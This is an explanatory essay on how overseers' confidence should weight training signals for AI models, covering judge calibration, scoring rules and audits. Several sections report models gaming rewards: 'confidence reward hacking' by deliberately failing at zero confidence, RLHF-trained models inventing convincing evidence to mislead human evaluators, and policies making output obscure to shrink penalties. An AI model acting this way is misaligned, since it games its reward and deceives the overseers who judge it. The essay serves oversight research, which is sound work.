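Language models that act as judges usually state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. When the models stated their own confidence, the calibration error ranged from 12 to 74 points out of 100.

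GPT-4o was right 49.7% of the time, with a calibration error of 39 points. If it was overconfident at every level, its stated confidence averaged about 89%. The weight $2p-1$ would then average 0.78, although its verdicts were no more accurate than coin tosses and should have had a weight of zero. Measuring confidence by votes or token probabilities gave even larger calibration errors, of 47 and 45 points.

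These models are from 2025, and JudgeBench is hard by design. The more accurate judges were generally better calibrated. Some of the weakest scored far below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so the largest errors may partly reflect how the test counted inconsistent or unusable verdicts.

Some overseers also tend to be more confident when they are wrong than when they are right. *VERDI* reports this for three Qwen3.5 judges, whose verdict-token probabilities predicted correctness with AUROCs between 0.32 and 0.49. Weighting training by those probabilities would favour the errors. The paper's own method checks whether the steps in a judge's written reasoning support its verdict, how evenly the individual claims split, and whether quotations appear in the source. This raised the AUROC to between 0.56 and 0.70. The method suits judges that check claims against a document, but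 it did slightly worse than guessing for a GPT-4.1-mini judge that looked for overpromising.

A developer with access to a judge's internal activations can use a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to those activations. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a judge's verdict was right, with the Brier score as the loss, and tested them on two benchmarks not used for training. The table compares the probes with the judges' stated confidence.

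| Judge | JudgeBench ECE, stated | JudgeBench ECE, probe | RewardBench ECE, stated | RewardBench ECE, probe | JudgeBench AUROC, stated | JudgeBench AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.188 | 0.119 | 0.038 | 0.145 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.059 | 0.027 | 0.106 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The probes cut the calibration error on JudgeBench by more than a third. On RewardBench, where the judges were usually right, the probes' confidence estimates were too low and increased the calibration error.

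The last two columns matter more for training. The probes brought average confidence closer to actual accuracy but were hardly better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. A developer who weighted verdicts by the probes' confidence would mostly shrink every verdict's weight by a similar factor, which Adam largely cancels. Probes also need labelled verdicts for training, and may need retraining whenever the judge changes.

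### Training for correctness can add to the problem

A reward for correct answers is the same whether the model was 51% or 99% sure, so it does not limit confidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO and an answer checker. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a version of expected calibration error that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

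Ma and colleagues show that a policy can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on a single correct answer if the reward has no term for variety. They also explain why adding a calibration term to the same reward tends to lower accuracy. When an overconfident model is more confident in its correct answers than in its incorrect ones, making the correct answers more likely also raises its confidence, but better calibration requires lowering it.

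To fix this, they apply the correctness reward only to the reasoning and the calibration reward only to the words that state the confidence. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this matched GRPO's accuracy and lowered ECE from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

Developers also train judges with reinforcement learning, which doesn't always harm calibration. Radharapu and colleagues tested three such judges, from the J1 family, on tasks with known answers. They compared each judge with the same model without this training. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the judge's stated confidence was higher for Llama 8B (0.213 against 0.174), lower for Llama 70B (0.074 against 0.131) and about the same for Qwen 32B.

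### People who look for agreement

A person who knows what the AI concluded may search for evidence that it was right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The participants knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They read its answer to a question and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

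After the research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a group that could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Their accuracy was about 74%, slightly below GPT-4's own. Ten people who worked without an AI answer reached 73%.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the extra confidence to confirmation bias. Some of it may instead come from misleading online evidence about the questions that misled GPT-4. Either way, a developer who weighted these reports by confidence would have strengthened some of the model's mistakes.

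In a separate study of 192 people, reading arguments for both answers made participants more accurate when the AI was wrong, but not more accurate overall. Their Brier score was also worse, at 0.376 compared with 0.329. Deferring to an AI that is right three times in four produces fairly good probabilities, so a person can get a good score without being able to spot the AI's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues tested only people, though they cite studies that found confirmation bias in language models too.

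### Why calibration doesn't last

A judge's calibration depends partly on the outputs it sees. Suppose a judge approves 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If half of the policy's answers are correct, 90% of the approved answers are correct, so 90% confidence in an approval is well calibrated.

Now suppose the developer moves on to harder problems, where only one answer in ten is correct. Out of 100 answers, the judge approves nine correct ones and nine wrong ones. Its skill hasn't changed, but only half of the answers it approves with 90% confidence are now correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge made a milder error of this kind on hard mathematics problems.

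Training can also teach the policy to write more convincing mistakes. If the judge then approves 40% of them, an approval is right only 69% of the time, even if half the answers are still correct. Recalibrating the judge would correct the 90% figure in both cases, but it wouldn't restore the judge's lost ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested whether a judge calibrated on one model's answers stays accurate for other policies. They adjusted the judge's scores to match GPT-5's ratings of the model's answers to prompts from the public site Chatbot Arena. The adjusted scores were also accurate on average for a near-copy of the model, a premium model and a version with a different prompt. But for a deliberately unhelpful policy, they were too high by 0.31 on a scale of 0 to 1. None of these policies had been trained against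 the judge, so the study doesn't show how quickly calibration would fail during reinforcement learning.

### Paying for honest doubt

When a developer trains or pays an overseer for its reports, a proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy. Suppose an overseer believes that A is better with probability $p$ but reports $c$. Its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

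The overseer can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when $c=p$. An overseer who is 55% sure expects a score of 0.25 if they report 55% and 0.41 if they report 95%.

Ordinary pay schemes can reward people for overstating their confidence. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid people to judge computer programs. A verdict given with 100% confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong. At 75% confidence it earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and answering "50%" always earned $2. Someone who was 55% sure could expect $5.40 by claiming 100%, $3.10 by claiming 75% and $2 by answering 50%. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage 50% answers, and they warn against treating the reported confidence levels as true probabilities.

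A proper scoring rule works only if the score is all the overseer cares about. Suppose an annotator also values influence over the model, and each unit of reported confidence is worth 0.2 points of score to them. If their true confidence is $p$, their best report is $p+0.1$, so someone who is 55% sure will claim 65%. Scoring also requires knowing which verdicts were right, so the developer can score only cases that have a known answer or a better judge.

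The rule can also fail if the same score covers both the answer and the confidence in it. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions and state a confidence $c$. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and reports zero confidence gets a perfect Brier score. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions from which the researchers had removed some source documents. The second column gives the expected reward for an honest report when the chance of being right is $p$.

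| Reward if right / if wrong | Expected reward | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ / $0$ | $p$ | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| $-(1-c)^2$ / $-c^2$ | $-p(1-p)$ | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $1-(1-c)^2$ / $-c^2$ | $p^2$ | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| $1-2(1-c)^2$ / $-2c^2$ | $2p^2-p$ | 53.0% | 9.6% |

In the third row, a better chance of being right always raises the expected reward, so the model has no reason to fail on purpose. In the last row, the expected reward is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%, while a deliberate mistake at zero confidence earns 0. So accuracy fell by more than half on the hard questions and by much less on the easy ones. Tan and colleagues call this behavior "confidence reward hacking", and found that models sometimes gave up with replies such as "Unknown".

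An AI judge that gives a verdict and a separate confidence could do the same. A developer can prevent this by asking only for the probability that A is better, because the judge then has no separate verdict to sacrifice.

Proper rules also differ in how much they penalize overconfidence relative to underconfidence. If the true probability is 75%, the rule in the third row lowers the expected reward by 0.04 whether the model reports 95% or 55%. Another rule in the study gives a reward of $c$ for a right answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. Reporting the true probability still maximizes the expected reward, but reporting 95% lowers it by 0.20 and reporting 55% lowers it by only 0.05. Models trained with rules that penalize overconfidence more tended to be less overconfident than models trained with rules that penalize underconfidence more, and a reward for correctness alone produced the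 most overconfidence. Training with the $c+\ln(1-c)$ rule reduced the Qwen model's accuracy on one set of easy mathematics problems to 33%, from 53% with the correctness reward, but reduced it little on the other datasets.

For an overseer, leaning towards caution makes some sense. Too little confidence slows the policy's learning, while too much teaches it mistakes.

### Answers that make people too confident

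In their main experiment, Wen and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with RLHF, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. Approval rose after training, but correctness hardly changed. The table shows how often people approved wrong outputs.

| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
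|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories | General reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the stories, people also approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programs, people were 75% confident in most of the additional wrong outputs they approved. Weighting by confidence would still have trained the model on many of these mistakes at half or full strength.

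A later replication casts doubt on how the models came to behave this way. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models never saw the stories. The training code had also cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The policy therefore usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't check its answers against the story, so training could only reward answers for sounding right.

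Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories and switched to a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they used the newer model but kept the shortened stories, although accuracy hardly improved. They didn't retrain models in the other two settings or repeat the study with people.

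The human results still show that people can become more confident and less accurate when they judge a model trained to score well with a poor overseer. But they are weak evidence that RLHF has this effect when the reward model can check the answers. The original set-up is closer to a case that should worry developers, where the task is too hard for both the policy and its overseer.

### Does down-weighting reward obscurity?

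Confidence weights can also reward a policy for making the overseer less sure. Suppose an overseer scores a bad output −1 with 95% confidence. If the weight is $2p-1$, where $p$ is the overseer's confidence, the weighted score is −0.9. If the policy instead produces an equally bad output that is harder to judge, and the overseer scores it −1 with only 55% confidence, the weighted score is −0.1, so the penalty shrinks by eight ninths.

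Pessimism can remove this advantage, but it also penalizes honest work that is hard to judge. If each output is worth +1 or −1, its expected value $m$ is the verdict times $2p-1$, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-m^2}$. The table compares confidence weights with pessimism that deducts 1.5 standard deviations from $m$.

| Output | Verdict and confidence | Confidence weight | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
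| Bad and clear | −1, 95% | −0.90 | −1.55 |
| Bad and obscure | −1, 55% | −0.10 | −1.59 |
| Good but difficult | +1, 55% | +0.10 | −1.39 |
| Good and clear | +1, 95% | +0.90 | +0.25 |

If the deduction is below about 1.4 standard deviations, a model would still benefit from making its work obscure. At 1.5 it no longer would, but good, difficult work then scores almost as badly as clear failure.

Good, clear work gets the best result under both methods, so the incentive to produce obscure output is strongest on tasks that the policy can't do well. Removing the weights doesn't always remove this incentive. Without them, an overseer whose verdicts vary from run to run would reject the obscure output 55% of the time and approve it 45%, which also averages −0.1. Weights create a new incentive mainly when the overseer always reports the likelier verdict.

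This effect has been argued for but not yet observed. The nearest evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, whose model wrote wrong programs that were harder to read after training, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow. But the reward came from two simple tests, so the model couldn't have increased its reward by making anyone doubtful. Chandna and colleagues suggest a simpler cause, a limit of 384 tokens on each program, which may have favoured dense code. The people who judged the programs also approved more of the wrong ones after training, so the obscurity seems to have misled them more than it made them hesitate. Obfuscated arguments in debates show that the tactic can work, but the debaters were people, not models in training.

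### Testing four safeguards

A developer can have an auditor check a random sample of the overseer's confident verdicts. If an overseer claims 95% confidence on 100 verdicts, about five should be wrong, and finding 15 would be strong evidence of overconfidence. Checking a claim of 99.9% would take thousands of verdicts. The auditor has to be better than the overseer. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved up to 70% of wrong answers, so a second group like them would miss most of the same mistakes. Recchia and colleagues' results are another reason to hide the first verdict from the auditor.

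An audit of confident verdicts can't catch obscure outputs, because the overseer isn't confident about them. Suppose the developer also sends an expert one in six of the outputs the overseer doubts, and gives any bad output the expert finds −5 instead of −0.1. The average penalty for an obscure bad output is then about −0.9, the same as for a clear one. Good, difficult work mostly avoids the −5, because the expert will usually approve it. But the large penalty makes training noisier and the expert's mistakes more harmful.

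Recalibrating on fresh outputs can also reduce what a model gains from being obscure. If new expert ratings show that 90% of the outputs on which a judge is 55% sure are bad, the corrected push on them is −0.8. Any good output that the judge can't tell apart from them gets −0.8 too. Landesberg and Narayan propose collecting a small set of trusted ratings for each new policy and checking that the judge's average error is close to zero. If it isn't, the developer recalibrates the judge or stops relying on its absolute scores. This check flagged their unhelpful policy. But it measures only the average error, so overrated bad outputs and underrated good ones could cancel out. They also designed it for comparing finished models, while reinforcement learning changes the policy with every update.

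Applying blame at full strength and weighting only praise by confidence would give the obscure bad output −1 whenever the overseer scored it as bad, but it could also teach the policy to avoid difficult tasks. Suppose the overseer is right about difficult outputs only 55% of the time. A good, difficult output would then get +0.1 in 55% of cases and −1 in the rest, an average of −0.40. An obscure bad one would average −0.51. If a refusal scored 0, the policy would do better by refusing than by producing either output.

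The developer can instead fix the weight before the overseer sees the output, using the overseer's record on similar tasks. If the overseer is right 80% of the time on a type of task, each verdict gets a weight of 0.6. The policy then can't shrink a penalty by writing obscurely unless that changes the verdict. However, a fixed weight doesn't reflect which individual verdicts are doubtful. Token probabilities, votes and probes preserve that information, but the policy can influence them because it writes the text that the overseer reads. *VERDI* and Radharapu et al. tested their confidence estimates on fixed sets of outputs, not on a policy that could learn to exploit them during training.
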